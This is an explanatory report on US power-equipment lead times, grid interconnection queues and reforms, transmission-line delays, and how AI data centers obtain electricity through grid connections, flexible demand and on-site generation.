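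Circuit breakers and switchgear, the cabinets that house breakers and switches, have received less attention and less money than transformers. Rystad puts 2026 lead times for standard medium-voltage switchgear at 24 to 32 weeks, less than the 44 weeks Wood Mackenzie found in 2025. For high-voltage breakers in Europe and North America, it gives two to three years, about as long as for a transformer. In the United States, prices rose by 47% for breakers and 50% for medium-voltage switchgear between 2021 and early 2025. Manufacturers have announced more than $2.6 billion of investment in this and related equipment since 2023, but almost $1.7 billion of that is for wire and cable.

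### New factories and Asian exports

Manufacturers have announced about $1.8 billion of new transformer capacity for the North American market since 2023. POWER lists the main projects.

| Maker and site | Cost | Planned result |
|---|---|---|
| Hitachi Energy, Virginia | $457 million | Largest US plant for large power transformers, by 2028 |
| Hitachi Energy, Quebec | CA$270 million | Nearly three times the site's output of large units |
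| Siemens Energy, North Carolina | $150 million | Its first US plant for large units, from early 2027 |
| Eaton, South Carolina | $340 million | Three-phase transformers, from 2027 |
| Virginia Transformer, Georgia | $40 million | 70% more output |
| HD Hyundai Electric, Alabama | Not given | 30% more US production by 2026 |

Siemens Energy has since raised its commitment in North Carolina to $421 million, according to pv magazine. Few of these plans include a count of the transformers to be built, so it is hard to say how much of the shortage they will remove. The Virginia Transformer project suggests that extending a working factory is much cheaper than building a new one.

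Rystad puts worldwide capacity for making power transformers at 4,700 gigavolt-amperes a year in 2025 and expects it to grow by a little over 10% by 2028. That is around 3% a year, well below the 11% a year that GE Vernova plans for gas turbines. The United States accounts for 35 to 40% of the added transformer capacity.

Existing factories could contribute more than new ones. Plants for large power transformers run at an average of about 70% of capacity worldwide, according to Fayyaz, who expects 80% by 2030. That rise alone would increase output by about 14%. Factories that build to order may never fill every production slot, so some of the idle capacity may not be usable. Even so, it is odd that nearly a third of capacity goes unused when buyers wait several years for a transformer.

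Much of the wait depends on where the transformer is made. Large power transformers take about 12 months to arrive in Asia. The Chinese maker JSHP has reportedly delivered 765,000-volt units to the United States in a year, while some European and American factories quoted three to six years. These cases support the broker Tarver's claim that utilities wait because they stay with familiar suppliers. Utilities have reason to be cautious, since a failed transformer can black out a city and a new supplier has no record on their network. American rules also discourage the use of Chinese equipment by limiting tax credits for projects that include it.

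How much Asia could export is uncertain. Rystad counts China, South Korea, India and Turkey as countries with spare capacity, but Fayyaz warns that domestic demand in China and India limits what their factories can sell abroad. One American utility could probably shorten its wait by years if it approved an Asian factory. If every utility did the same, the Asian queues would grow and the gain would shrink.

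### Forecasts of an end to the shortage

Most forecasters expect the shortage to ease, but few expect it to end soon. Rystad thinks lead times could start to fall within about a year of its 2026 report as expanded plants open. In August 2025, Wood Mackenzie expected the American shortfall in power transformers to shrink from 30% to 5% by 2030, and the shortfall in step-up units from 47% to 14%. *Mind the gap*, by Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske, forecasts that the step-up shortage will fall from more than 700 units to 140. Even so, Benjamin Boucher of Wood Mackenzie expected supply constraints to last "well into the 2030s", according to the company's *Power transformers and distribution transformers will face supply deficits*.

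The forecast for step-up units depends on demand as well as on new factories. Wood Mackenzie expects federal cuts in support for wind and solar power to reduce orders. If builders of gas plants and data centers take the places that solar developers give up, the queue will shorten more slowly. That outcome has become more likely since the forecast appeared. In April 2026 Wood Mackenzie estimated that the American market for data-center electrical equipment could grow from $20 billion to $65 billion by 2030 (Marshall, 2026, *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B*).

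Manufacturers could not respond quickly to a second wave of orders, because their factory equipment also has long lead times. Bruno Melles, who runs Hitachi Energy's transformer business, told pv magazine that some of the machinery for making large units takes two to four years to obtain. Machinery ordered at the end of 2026 would arrive between late 2028 and late 2030, and the company would still have to install it and train people to use it.

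## Why does it take years to connect to the grid or build a transmission line?

A developer with a turbine and a transformer on order still needs permission to connect to the grid. American power plants that began operating in 2025 had typically requested it more than five years earlier. A factory or data center that wants a large supply of power applies separately and joins a different queue. If the existing lines are full, power plants and large customers may also have to wait for a new transmission line, which can take ten years or more.

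### What a grid operator checks

Electricity flows along every available path, so a new power plant can overload a line a hundred miles away. Before a plant may connect, the grid operator (a local utility or a regional body such as PJM) adds it to a computer model of the network. Engineers simulate the busiest hours, removing one line or transformer at a time to see whether the others would overheat. They also check that nearby circuit breakers could interrupt a short circuit once the new plant adds to the current, and that generators would stay in step after a fault.

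If the plant would cause a problem, the operator works out which upgrades would solve it, such as thicker wire, a new transformer or a whole new line. It then estimates the cost and assigns it to developers. The studies end in an interconnection agreement, a contract that sets the plant's operating terms and its share of the costs (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, *Queued Up*, 2025). In much of the United States, the developer pays for most of the upgrades, even when later plants benefit from them.

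The result for one project depends on the projects ahead of it. Suppose a line has room for another 300 megawatts, and three developers each ask to connect 200 megawatts. The first plant fits. The second would overload the line, so its developer gets a $60 million bill for an upgrade that would also make room for the third. If the second developer sees the bill and withdraws, the third plant would overload the line. The operator has to redo its study, and the third developer, who expected to pay nothing, now owes $60 million. If the first developer withdraws instead, the second plant fits without an upgrade and the third developer again gets the bill.

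A real queue contains thousands of such dependencies. Rand and colleagues counted 10,303 active requests at the end of 2024, more than 2,200 of them with a single operator in the Midwest. Late withdrawals cause the most trouble because other developers have already planned around the project. Of the 2024 withdrawals whose stage is known, more than a third came late, during the final engineering study or after an agreement.

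### From single studies to groups

The American procedure for connecting generators to the grid dates from 2003, when developers proposed fewer and larger plants, according to *Queued Up* (Seel, 2025). Most operators studied requests one at a time, in order of arrival. An early place in line was valuable and cheap to get, so developers applied before they had land or a customer, and sometimes applied at several sites to see where connecting would cost least. Many then withdrew, which led to more restudies and longer waits. The longer waits gave developers a reason to apply even earlier.

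In July 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, ordered grid operators to study projects in groups. Its Order 2023 replaced "first come, first served" with "first ready, first served". Developers now pay larger deposits, face penalties for withdrawing, and must control 90% of the land for a project before they apply. Operators also pay penalties if they miss study deadlines.

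In the example, a group study would cover all three plants, and each developer might pay $20 million. If one developer withdrew, the other two plants would still overload the line, and their developers would each owe $30 million. If the higher bill led one of them to withdraw too, the last plant would fit without any upgrade. Grouping shares the cost and cuts the number of studies, but one withdrawal can still cause another. Deposits and land rules are supposed to keep out the projects most likely to leave.

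The change caused delays. PJM stopped reviewing new requests in 2022 while it worked through old ones, and the application window for its first new group did not close until April 2026. California's queue fell from 363 GW in 2023 to 182 GW in 2026, according to an August analysis by S&P Global (2026). Battery projects account for more than half of that drop.

Texas avoids much of the problem by limiting what the studies cover. ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, connects plants without requiring upgrades to the wider network, and orders some plants to reduce output if lines become crowded. Developers accept the risk of selling less power in exchange for a faster connection. Rand and colleagues found that since 2010 a request in Texas has taken about 23 months on average to reach an agreement, compared with 35 months for a similar kind of service in other regions. A sheet from the US Senate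 Energy and Natural Resources Committee promoting a bill to extend this approach claims that Texas connects projects about two years faster than the rest of the country.

### How long projects wait and how many get built

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's annual count, also called *Queued Up*, is the best record of the American queues. The American Public Power Association summarised the 2026 edition, which covers requests to the end of 2025. The mid-2026 column below comes from *Queues Are Healing* (2026), a newsletter from Interconnection.fyi, the company that collects data for the laboratory.

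| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity in the queue | 2,290 GW | 2,061 GW | 1,919 GW |
| Withdrawn | More than 700 GW in the year | More than 750 GW in the year | 245 GW in six months |
| Typical wait from request to operation | 4.6 years | More than 5 years | 4.8 years |

The two counts differ slightly. Interconnection.fyi puts the 2025 withdrawals at 733 GW, and its figures imply that the queue began 2026 at about 1,990 GW, so part of the apparent fall since the end of 2025 is a difference in counting. S&P Global (2026) gives an even lower total, 1,740 GW for June 2026. All three counts show a shrinking queue, which peaked at nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023.

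The wait has lengthened over two decades. Plants completed in 2008 took 22 months from request to operation, and those completed in 2015 took 36 months, according to Rand and colleagues. *Transmission grid connection processes improving, but still too slow and unpredictable* (2026) reports that the median had reached 60 months by 2025. Its publisher, Advanced Energy United, is a trade group for clean-energy companies, which want faster connections, but its figure agrees with the laboratory's.

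Only 13% of the capacity that developers asked to connect between 2000 and 2020 was operating by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. More than 40% of projects withdraw even after signing a connection agreement. Developers withdraw because of connection costs, but also because they can't get permits, equipment, finance or a buyer for the power. The record withdrawals in 2025 probably reflect decision deadlines for very large study groups and changes to federal tax law, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data* (2026).

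The size of the queue is therefore a poor guide to future supply. The 2,061 GW waiting at the end of 2025 exceeds the capacity of the whole American power plant fleet, which Rand and colleagues put at about 1,320 GW at the end of 2024. Building 13% of the queue would add about 270 GW, or a fifth of the fleet's present capacity. Alternatively, if 40% of the 536 GW that already had a draft or signed agreement drops out, about 320 GW would remain. The first estimate may be too low, because the recent withdrawals removed many of the weakest projects. But much of the queue is solar, wind and batteries, which provide less steady power per gigawatt than gas plants, and batteries only store power generated elsewhere.

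Active requests to connect gas plants to the grid have been growing while all others shrink, rising from 247 GW to 305 GW in the first half of 2026 by Interconnection.fyi's count. Gas projects are also completed more often than others, but their developers need turbines that are already sold out years ahead.

### Signs of improvement in 2026

The reform's early effects look good. Projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, down from 35 months for those that withdrew in 2025. Developers are finding out sooner that a project will not work. In one group of requests in the central states, 126 projects totaling 28.5 GW withdrew as soon as their developers saw the first results, at a point when fewer other developers had plans that depended on them.

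Some of the improvement is only bookkeeping. PJM removed old applicants that missed its April deadline to reapply for its first group. These removals accounted for 43 GW of the half-year's withdrawals.

The fall in the typical wait from 5.5 to 4.8 years, on Interconnection.fyi's figures, is also weak evidence that the new rules have shortened waits. A plant that came online in early 2026 after 4.8 years joined the queue in 2021, and most regions adopted the new rules only in 2024. The fall probably has more to do with which projects happened to finish in those six months. The rules' effect on completed plants should become visible around the end of the decade.

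Deepak Ramlatchan, a FERC official, said in October 2026 that an operator can now finish the grid connection process for a new plant in 375 days at best and roughly two years or more at worst, according to The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers* (2026). These figures probably cover the studies and the agreement, since the median time from request to agreement was still well over three years in 2025.

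Some projects skip most of the queue by taking over another plant's connection rights. The Vanguard USA reports that all three American reactor restart projects have used such transfers in some form. Duane Arnold in Iowa is using rights from a solar plant, and FERC approved a transfer from a gas-and-oil plant to Crane in Pennsylvania. Several operators have also opened temporary fast lanes for plants they consider essential to reliability. Advanced Energy United complains that these mostly help expensive fossil and nuclear plants. Plants in a fast lane also use engineers' time and spare line capacity that would otherwise go to projects in the ordinary queue.

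### After the agreement

Getting permission to connect is only part of the wait. Plants completed in 2024 took a median of 35 months to go from signing a connection agreement to starting operation, up from 11 months for plants completed in 2007, according to Rand and colleagues. The sample covers only 1,161 projects, and Californian solar plants, which often took more than four years, raise the figure. The main causes of delay for those plants were finding a buyer for the power, getting permits and waiting for transmission upgrades.

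The transmission owner, usually a utility, builds the grid upgrades, and the developer has little control over the schedule. Advanced Energy United describes delays in this work as persistent and hard to see from outside, and wants operators to report more about them. The upgrades also need transformers and high-voltage breakers, the same equipment that delays power plants.

### The separate queue for large users

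Grid operators do a similar review before a factory or data center connects, checking whether the lines can carry the extra load and whether there are enough power plants to supply it. Local utilities used to handle these requests without much difficulty because few customers asked for more than tens of megawatts. Data center developers in Texas now commonly ask for a gigawatt.

By July 2026, large users had asked ERCOT for 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centers. The Texas record for actual demand, set that month, is 91 GW, according to POWER Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). Kern's *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (2026) reports that Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". A developer can apply to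 several utilities at once and build wherever it gets an answer first, so one data center may appear in the queue three or four times.

A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires users of 75 megawatts or more to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, prove that they control a site and commit money before ERCOT studies their requests. New large users must also accept cuts to their supply in an emergency. Under draft rules, a developer that withdraws would get back only 20% of what is left of its deposit after paying the utility's costs.

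On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the queue and paused approvals until it was complete. ERCOT also halted "Batch Zero", its first group study of large users. *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that the order may not apply to data centers that rely entirely on on-site generation, or to those in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports a BloombergNEF estimate that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of projects and cost their developers up to $15 billion. That is about a tenth of the queue, which suggests that BloombergNEF considers most of the rest too early or too doubtful to be delayed.

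In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits, which the state resumed issuing in mid-November. By then 93% of 465 projects had answered the audit, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The return of environmental permits did not by itself reopen approvals for grid connections, and ERCOT planned to report its findings on December 10. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised another pause when she takes office in January. Developers in Texas thus face political delays of uncertain length on top of the technical queue.

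### New federal rules for large users

Federal action began in October 2025, when the Energy Department asked FERC to consider national rules for electricity users above 20 megawatts, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026). In December FERC ordered PJM to write rules for users located beside a power plant. These users can now choose a service that limits how much they draw from the grid, or one that lets PJM cut them off when lines are crowded. A grid has to be big enough for its busiest hours, so a customer that draws no power then needs fewer upgrades and can connect sooner. If an existing plant switches from supplying the whole region to supplying a user next door, its owner pays for the upgrades the grid then needs, as Jones Day's *FERC Issues Anticipated Order On Data Center Co-Location In PJM Region* (2026) explains.

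On June 18, 2026, FERC told all six regional operators under its authority to justify their rules for large electricity users or propose better ones. ERCOT, the Texas operator, is outside FERC's authority because the Texas grid is almost separate from the rest of the country. The proposals arrived in November. They share some tools, such as deposits, size thresholds and flexible service, but do not amount to one national rule, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). A company that wants factories in Ohio and California will therefore face two procedures.

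The largest proposed change is PJM's plan to study large users and new power plants together in one 12-month process, which PJM says should be twice as fast as the current one. Studying them together makes sense because a new plant beside a new data center may remove the need for a line that either would require alone. But the first application window would not open until late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026), so the first results would come around the end of 2028.

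FERC may also refuse the plan. On October 9 it rejected most of an earlier PJM proposal, which would have cut power to large users first if they had not brought matching new generation. FERC found that that proposal intruded on the states' powers and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). Federal law leaves retail supply to the states, so FERC cannot simply write one procedure for the whole country.

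### A queue outside the United States

Great Britain had the same problem on a smaller grid. Its queue of generation and storage projects passed 700 GW in 2025, though the country's peak demand is below 60 GW, and some developers received connection dates in the late 2030s. The national grid operator, NESO, then reordered the whole queue. Like the American reform, it kept projects that had land and were making progress with planning permission, but it also considered whether the government's energy plan needed that kind of plant in that region. By December 2025 it had chosen about 280 GW to connect by 2035.

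Britain's method removes surplus projects faster than deposits do, because even a ready project can lose its place if the region has enough of that type. But the result depends on the government's forecast. If industrial demand grew much faster than planned, the list would contain too few plants, and the operator would have to choose again.

### Why a transmission line takes a decade

Building a new transmission line in an advanced economy typically takes four to eight years, according to the International Energy Agency. Large lines that cross several American states often take about ten. Physical construction usually takes only two or three of those years.

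Planners first have to show that the line is needed and agree on who pays. Agreeing on who pays can be harder than the engineering, because the benefits of a long line are spread over millions of customers in several states. The developer then chooses a route and negotiates with hundreds of landowners. Each state on the route has to approve the line, and a state that the line only passes through has little reason to. If the route crosses federal land, a federal agency reviews the effects on wildlife, historic sites and scenery, and opponents can challenge the result in court. A change to the route at any stage may reopen approvals the developer already has.

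The SunZia line, which runs about 550 miles from wind farms in New Mexico to Arizona, is an extreme case. Its developers proposed it in 2006. The federal government approved a route in 2015, but New Mexico's regulators rejected the application in 2018, and the developers later moved part of the line to avoid a military test range. The federal government gave final approval in May 2023. Construction started that September, about 17 years after the proposal, and the owner, Pattern Energy, aimed to begin operation in 2026.

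Construction is quicker partly because crews can pour foundations, raise towers and string wire on many sections at once, so a line twice as long needs more crews but not twice the time. The stations at each end often take longer to finish because they need transformers, breakers and, for a direct-current line such as SunZia, converters that only a few companies make. China has built long lines much faster, as Texas once did.

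The United States has built few high-voltage transmission lines recently. The consultancy Grid Strategies found that the country completed about 1,700 miles of lines of 345,000 volts or more a year in the early 2010s, 55 miles in 2023 and 322 miles in 2024. One large project can make up most of a year's total, and the SunZia line alone is longer than everything completed in 2023 and 2024 together, but the long-term decline is clear. Utilities have not cut their spending on transmission, but much of it goes to replacing old equipment and to shorter local lines, which need fewer approvals.

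### Putting better wire on existing towers

Replacing the wire on existing towers is a faster way to carry more power. Current heats the wire, which makes it expand and sag, so operators have to limit the current to keep the wire from hanging dangerously low. Most lines use aluminium strands around a steel core, which adds weight and expands as it warms.

Newer wires have a core of carbon fibre or another composite, which is lighter and stronger than steel and expands much less when heated. Because the core is thinner, the wire can hold more aluminium without being thicker or heavier. The line can run hotter without sagging too far and often carry about twice the current on the same towers. The route and landowners stay the same, so the work needs few new approvals, and a utility can usually finish it in one to three years.

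Rewiring helps mainly on lines up to roughly 50 miles long, where heat limits how much power they can carry. On longer lines, falling voltage or the risk that distant generators fall out of step with the grid sets a lower limit, and better wire does little about either. Carrying more current also wastes more energy. If a new wire has three-quarters of the resistance of the old one and carries twice the current, its losses triple while the power delivered only doubles. Utilities have to switch off the line for most of the work, which they can do only in seasons of low demand. They may also need larger transformers and breakers at each end. Rewiring can therefore add a lot of capacity near cities and power plants within a few years, but it can't replace a long line from a new solar region.

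### Sorting the delays

The delays so far fall into three kinds, and some steps contain more than one.

| Step | Kind of delay | Rough time in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Studies and agreement for a power plant | Paperwork | Over 3 years |
| Step-up transformer | Equipment | 2½ to 3 years |
| High-voltage circuit breakers | Equipment | 2 to 3 years |
| From agreement to a working plant | All three | About 3 years |
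| Planning and approval of a long line | Paperwork | 7 years or more |
| Building a long line | Construction | 2 to 3 years |
| Rewiring an existing line | Mostly construction | 1 to 3 years |

Paperwork takes the longest, and some of it is necessary because connecting plants without checking them would risk blackouts. But the checks themselves seem to take much less time than the procedure around them. Rand and colleagues found that plants of 5 to 20 megawatts reached an agreement in a median of 18 months, while every larger size group took about 30. FERC's longer procedure applies above 20 megawatts. A 500-megawatt plant doesn't take much longer than a 50-megawatt one, as it should if engineering difficulty set the time. Small plants cause fewer problems on the grid, however, so the procedure may not explain the whole gap.

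The times in the table can overlap, because a developer can order equipment while the studies continue. A transformer ordered on the day of the application would arrive at about the time the agreement was ready. Few developers take that risk, since most applications are withdrawn and a custom transformer is hard to use at another site. Many order only after the agreement, so one delay follows the other. An operator that gave a reliable answer in one year would save more than the two years it cut from the studies, because developers could order equipment earlier with less risk. Manufacturers would also have a better idea of which orders were real.

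## Did power shortages stop the AI data-center boom?

Power shortages have delayed many AI data centers and made them more expensive, but they have not stopped the boom. AI companies can spend more and are less willing to wait than almost any other buyer of electricity, so their experience shows how far money can shorten the waits for turbines, transformers and grid connections. The evidence is still incomplete, because the large data centers that opened in 2024 and 2025 secured their power in 2022 and 2023, before the rush, as Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025) point out in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*. Sites that sought power later are only now starting to open.

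### How much power the boom needs

Running all the AI chips that makers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, according to Epoch AI, which is roughly New York State's peak demand. Epoch AI counted the chips sold by five large makers since 2022, multiplied each type by its rated power, and scaled the total by 2.5 to allow for servers, cooling and other equipment. The method treats every chip as running at full power, even if it is sitting in a warehouse. The estimate therefore shows how much power chip buyers wanted, which may be more than they had.

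Data-center power has been doubling roughly every year, according to the Epoch AI guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). At that rate, 30 GW would become about 60 GW by the end of 2026. The record for a single data center has grown faster, doubling every ten months since mid-2024, according to *AI energy use*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings. These trends show no sign of a halt, though they can't show how fast the boom would have gone with unlimited power.

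Forecasts for 2030 vary widely. Ostrovsky expects American AI data centers to need 100 GW if the trend holds, not far below the roughly 120 GW that all of American industry drew on average in 2025. McKinsey's *Powering AI* includes a scenario in which data centers of all kinds add about 120 GW of demand. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, forecast that yearly additions will grow from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030. If they grow evenly, they will total about 260 GW over the five years. Their employer, the research firm SemiAnalysis, sells forecasts to companies that profit from the boom, and its figures are the highest of the three.

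### The case that power is the limit

Heads of AI companies say they can't get enough power. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, who predicts that every future data center will be "power-limited", and Mark Zuckerberg, who says Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast in late 2025 that he had chips in storage that he could not plug in. He lacked finished buildings with a power supply, so slow construction may explain part of the problem. The US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, also blamed a lack of power for the slow pace of building, according to Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook*. The companies would gain from faster permits and Wright wanted to loosen regulation, so their statements are weak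 evidence on their own. But *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, also treats electricity as the tightest constraint on American computing.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues make the best numerical case. They estimate the American grid's spare firm capacity. Firm capacity is the output a grid operator can count on when supply is tightest. They expect the country to add only about 15 GW of it a year for all customers, including data centers, and calculate that the spare capacity will run out by 2027. Developers are adding more than 20 GW of solar panels and more than 20 GW of batteries a year, but little of this is firm. Solar panels produce nothing after sunset, and once a grid has enough four-hour batteries to cover short shortages, adding more does little to cover longer ones.

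The effects of power shortages have begun to appear. In its capacity auction for 2027–28, the grid operator PJM secured a reserve of 14.4% above peak demand instead of its 20% target, a gap of about 6.5 GW. The smaller reserve leaves less room for another gigawatt-scale customer, though it does not mean there will be blackouts. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also describe utilities that promise a site 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because transformers and high-voltage breakers won't arrive sooner.

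Delayed and cancelled sites are harder to interpret. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that slow permits forced developers to replace their planned generators with less polluting fuel cells at a site in New Jersey and at Project Jupiter, a New Mexico site that the cloud company Oracle plans to use. A late pipeline also held up Project Jupiter. Both sites had planned to generate their own power, so their delays show that avoiding the grid can cause delays too. Other failures had little to do with electricity. Latitude Media's *The great electron race* reports that Fermi, a company planning a huge gas-powered campus in Texas, lost a third of its share value in a day after a prospective tenant ended a $150 million funding deal.

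Many cancelled projects were never likely to be built. McKinsey found that requests to connect large users to American grids add up to nine times the demand it expects by 2030. Most of those requests will disappear, so cancellations will look alarming even if construction continues as planned. Construction is a better guide than cancellations. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Stargate, a data-center venture led by OpenAI, had 0.3 GW running in Abilene, Texas, and six more American sites under construction. The venture aims for more than 9 GW by 2029, so it has yet to show that it can get power for most of its planned capacity.

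### Why Epoch AI expected supply to keep up

In December 2025 Anson Ho and three colleagues argued in an Epoch AI newsletter that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, an argument Ostrovsky later summarized. American power generation has hardly grown for decades, which they attribute to flat demand rather than an inability to build. If suppliers had been unable to meet demand, electricity prices should have risen, but after inflation they stayed roughly flat from the early 2000s to 2024.

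Electricity is cheap compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can also afford expensive power. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs about $30 billion, of which $20 billion is for chips. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts power generation at about 7% of a data center's cost. Paying twice as much for the power plant to get it sooner would therefore raise the total cost by only about 7%.

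That share is probably too low for a site that generates its own power, because it is based on a cost of about $1 billion per gigawatt of generation. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a complete on-site plant for a gigawatt of computing costs about $5 billion, including spare machines and the extra power for cooling. Adding that to Asterisk's $30 billion brings the total to about $35 billion. Paying double for the plant would then raise the project's cost by 14%, which a builder in a hurry might still accept.

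The final argument is that several sources of power can be added quickly. Ostrovsky names on-site gas turbines, solar power, and brief cuts in electricity use that would free up grid capacity. A single campus might need more power than any one plant can supply, since the largest in the United States can produce about 7 GW and training a leading AI model could require 10 GW by 2030. The developer could then link several data centers by fibre-optic cable and train the model across them.

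Ostrovsky argues that supply will "probably" keep up, but two parts of the argument have weakened. First, prices no longer suggest plentiful supply. Wholesale electricity in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest cost 76% more in early 2026 than a year before, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Second, turbine makers are expanding only modestly, so a high bid mostly moves one buyer ahead of another. Outbidding others works for AI companies because they are a small part of the world's demand for power equipment, but it could not work for a whole economy trying to expand at once.

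### Plants without enough wires

Works in Progress agrees with the company heads that electricity holds back the boom, but argues that the country has enough of it and that the trouble lies in connecting customers to existing power plants. In 2023, full lines and similar inefficiencies cost American grids $11.5 billion, 45% more than the year before, because operators had to run expensive plants close to customers while cheaper ones further away stood idle. New plants that could ease the problem are also delayed because connection studies take years, as the previous section explained.

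The essay's best evidence is how much equipment sits idle outside the busiest hours. For half the hours of 2024, Texas left 42% of its generating capacity unused. *Out of Thin Air*, from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, makes the same point about the national grid, which has more supply than it needs most of the time.

The grid has both a shortage of firm capacity and a surplus of idle plants because they occur at different hours. A data center that needs full power even in the worst hour of the year requires new plants, which a better connection process alone will not provide. Works in Progress itself reports that PJM failed to buy enough capacity and that ERCOT forecasts a shortfall in Texas for summer 2028. A data center that can give up power in the worst hours needs much less new capacity.

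### How much capacity brief cuts would free

Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 how much new demand American grids could serve if large users accepted such cuts. They took several years of hourly demand in 22 grid regions, which together cover about 95% of the country's peak, and added a constant new load to every hour. They assumed the new users would cut back whenever total demand would otherwise exceed the region's past seasonal peak. They then raised the new load until the cuts reached a chosen share of the energy those users would otherwise consume in a year.

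The regions could take on 76 GW of new demand with cuts of 0.25%, or 126 GW with cuts of 1%. A 0.25% cut is equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year, though most cuts would be partial and spread over more hours. The 76 GW is about three-quarters of the demand that Ostrovsky projects for American AI data centers in 2030.

The cuts would cost little. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of rented AI computing earns $10 to $12 billion a year, so losing 0.25% of it to the cuts would cost $25 to $30 million. On-site plants cost hundreds of times as much. A data center could also keep running on batteries or backup generators during the cuts.

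But the Duke estimate treats each region as a single pool, so it doesn't show whether a particular line or substation has room for a particular campus. It also assumes that existing plants would be available for many more hours than they run now. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports that advisers to the Energy Secretary see flexible computing as useful but still want more firm power, mainly from new gas plants together with solar, wind and batteries. If AI demand continued to double every year, it would use up the 76 GW of spare capacity around the end of the decade, and each new data center after that would need new generation.

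### Making power on site

Builders who can't wait for the grid generate their own power, usually from natural gas. The waits and costs below for gas equipment come from Pandey and colleagues at the end of 2025, when both were rising. The costs include installation. The solar figure is a rough calculation for round-the-clock supply.

| Source of power | Time to get it | Cost per kilowatt | Supply |
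|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft-derived turbines | 18 to 36 months, 12 for some small ones | $1,700–2,000 | One new maker aims for 0.2 GW in 2027 and 2 GW in 2029 |
| Small industrial turbines | 12 to 36 months, under 12 if used | $1,500–1,800 | Caterpillar made about 0.6 GW a year in 2020–24 and plans 2.5 times its 2024 output by 2030 |
| Piston engines | 15 to 24 months | $1,700–2,000 | Caterpillar plans to double output by 2030 |
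| Fuel cells | Weeks to install after delivery | $3,000–4,000 | Bloom Energy aims for 2 GW a year by the end of 2026 |
| Solar with batteries | Roughly 1 to 2 years to build | About $9,000 | New US panels and batteries could supply about 4 GW of steady power a year |

Most aircraft-derived turbines produce 30 to 60 megawatts. Some arrive on two trailers, and crews can usually install one within a month. They burn more fuel for the same output than large gas plants, which use their hot exhaust to make steam and so get 50 to 80% more power from the same gas than a turbine running alone. Aircraft-derived models also need the same kind of cast blades as jet engines and heavy-duty turbines. Industrial turbines of 5 to 50 megawatts run cooler and cost less to maintain, but take about 20 minutes to reach full power.

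Piston engines work like car engines, but the largest are the size of a bus. They run at 600 to 700°C, so most of their parts can be made of ordinary cast iron, steel and aluminium. Each produces only 3 to 20 MW, so a 2 GW plant might need 500 of them, including spares. If each engine needed a small service every 2,000 hours, staff would do about 40 services a week. The larger engines are also heavy and can take ten months to install.

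Fuel cells produce electricity from natural gas without burning it. Oxygen passes through a hot ceramic layer and combines with hydrogen from the gas, which releases electricity. Fuel cells emit carbon dioxide but very little of the pollution that air permits limit, so delayed projects switch to them. They cost about twice as much as turbines, and their cells wear out in five to six years.

Solar panels and batteries avoid both the turbine queue and the air permit. Cipher's *Here are four fast solutions in the current 'race' for power* quotes Jigar Shah, a former US energy official, who considers them the only way to meet American growth targets. A site in a sunny state would need about 5 GW of panels to supply a steady gigawatt, since panels average about a quarter of their rated output and batteries lose some energy. It would also need about 16 GWh of batteries to last the night. At typical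 American prices of about $1.1 billion per GW for panels and $200 million per GWh for batteries, the system would cost almost $9 billion, nearly double Holbrook and colleagues' figure for an on-site gas plant. The panels would cover around 45 square miles, and the site would still need another source during a cloudy week. Many data centers may use solar to save fuel and keep gas generators for the night.

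New nuclear plants will come too late to matter this decade. Data-center operators had signed conditional deals for 45 GW of small reactors by early 2026, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024, according to IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. But most of these designs have not yet been built.

### What the grid normally provides

When a generator on the grid fails, hundreds of others can make up for it, but an isolated site has to buy its own spares. For a 200-megawatt data center, Pandey and colleagues suggest nine 30-megawatt turbines, or 270 megawatts in all. Seven carry the load, an eighth starts if one fails, and the ninth stands in during maintenance. Meta's first on-site plant in Ohio has 306 megawatts of equipment to deliver the same 200. It mixes four kinds of turbine and engine, apparently because its builder bought whatever could arrive in time.

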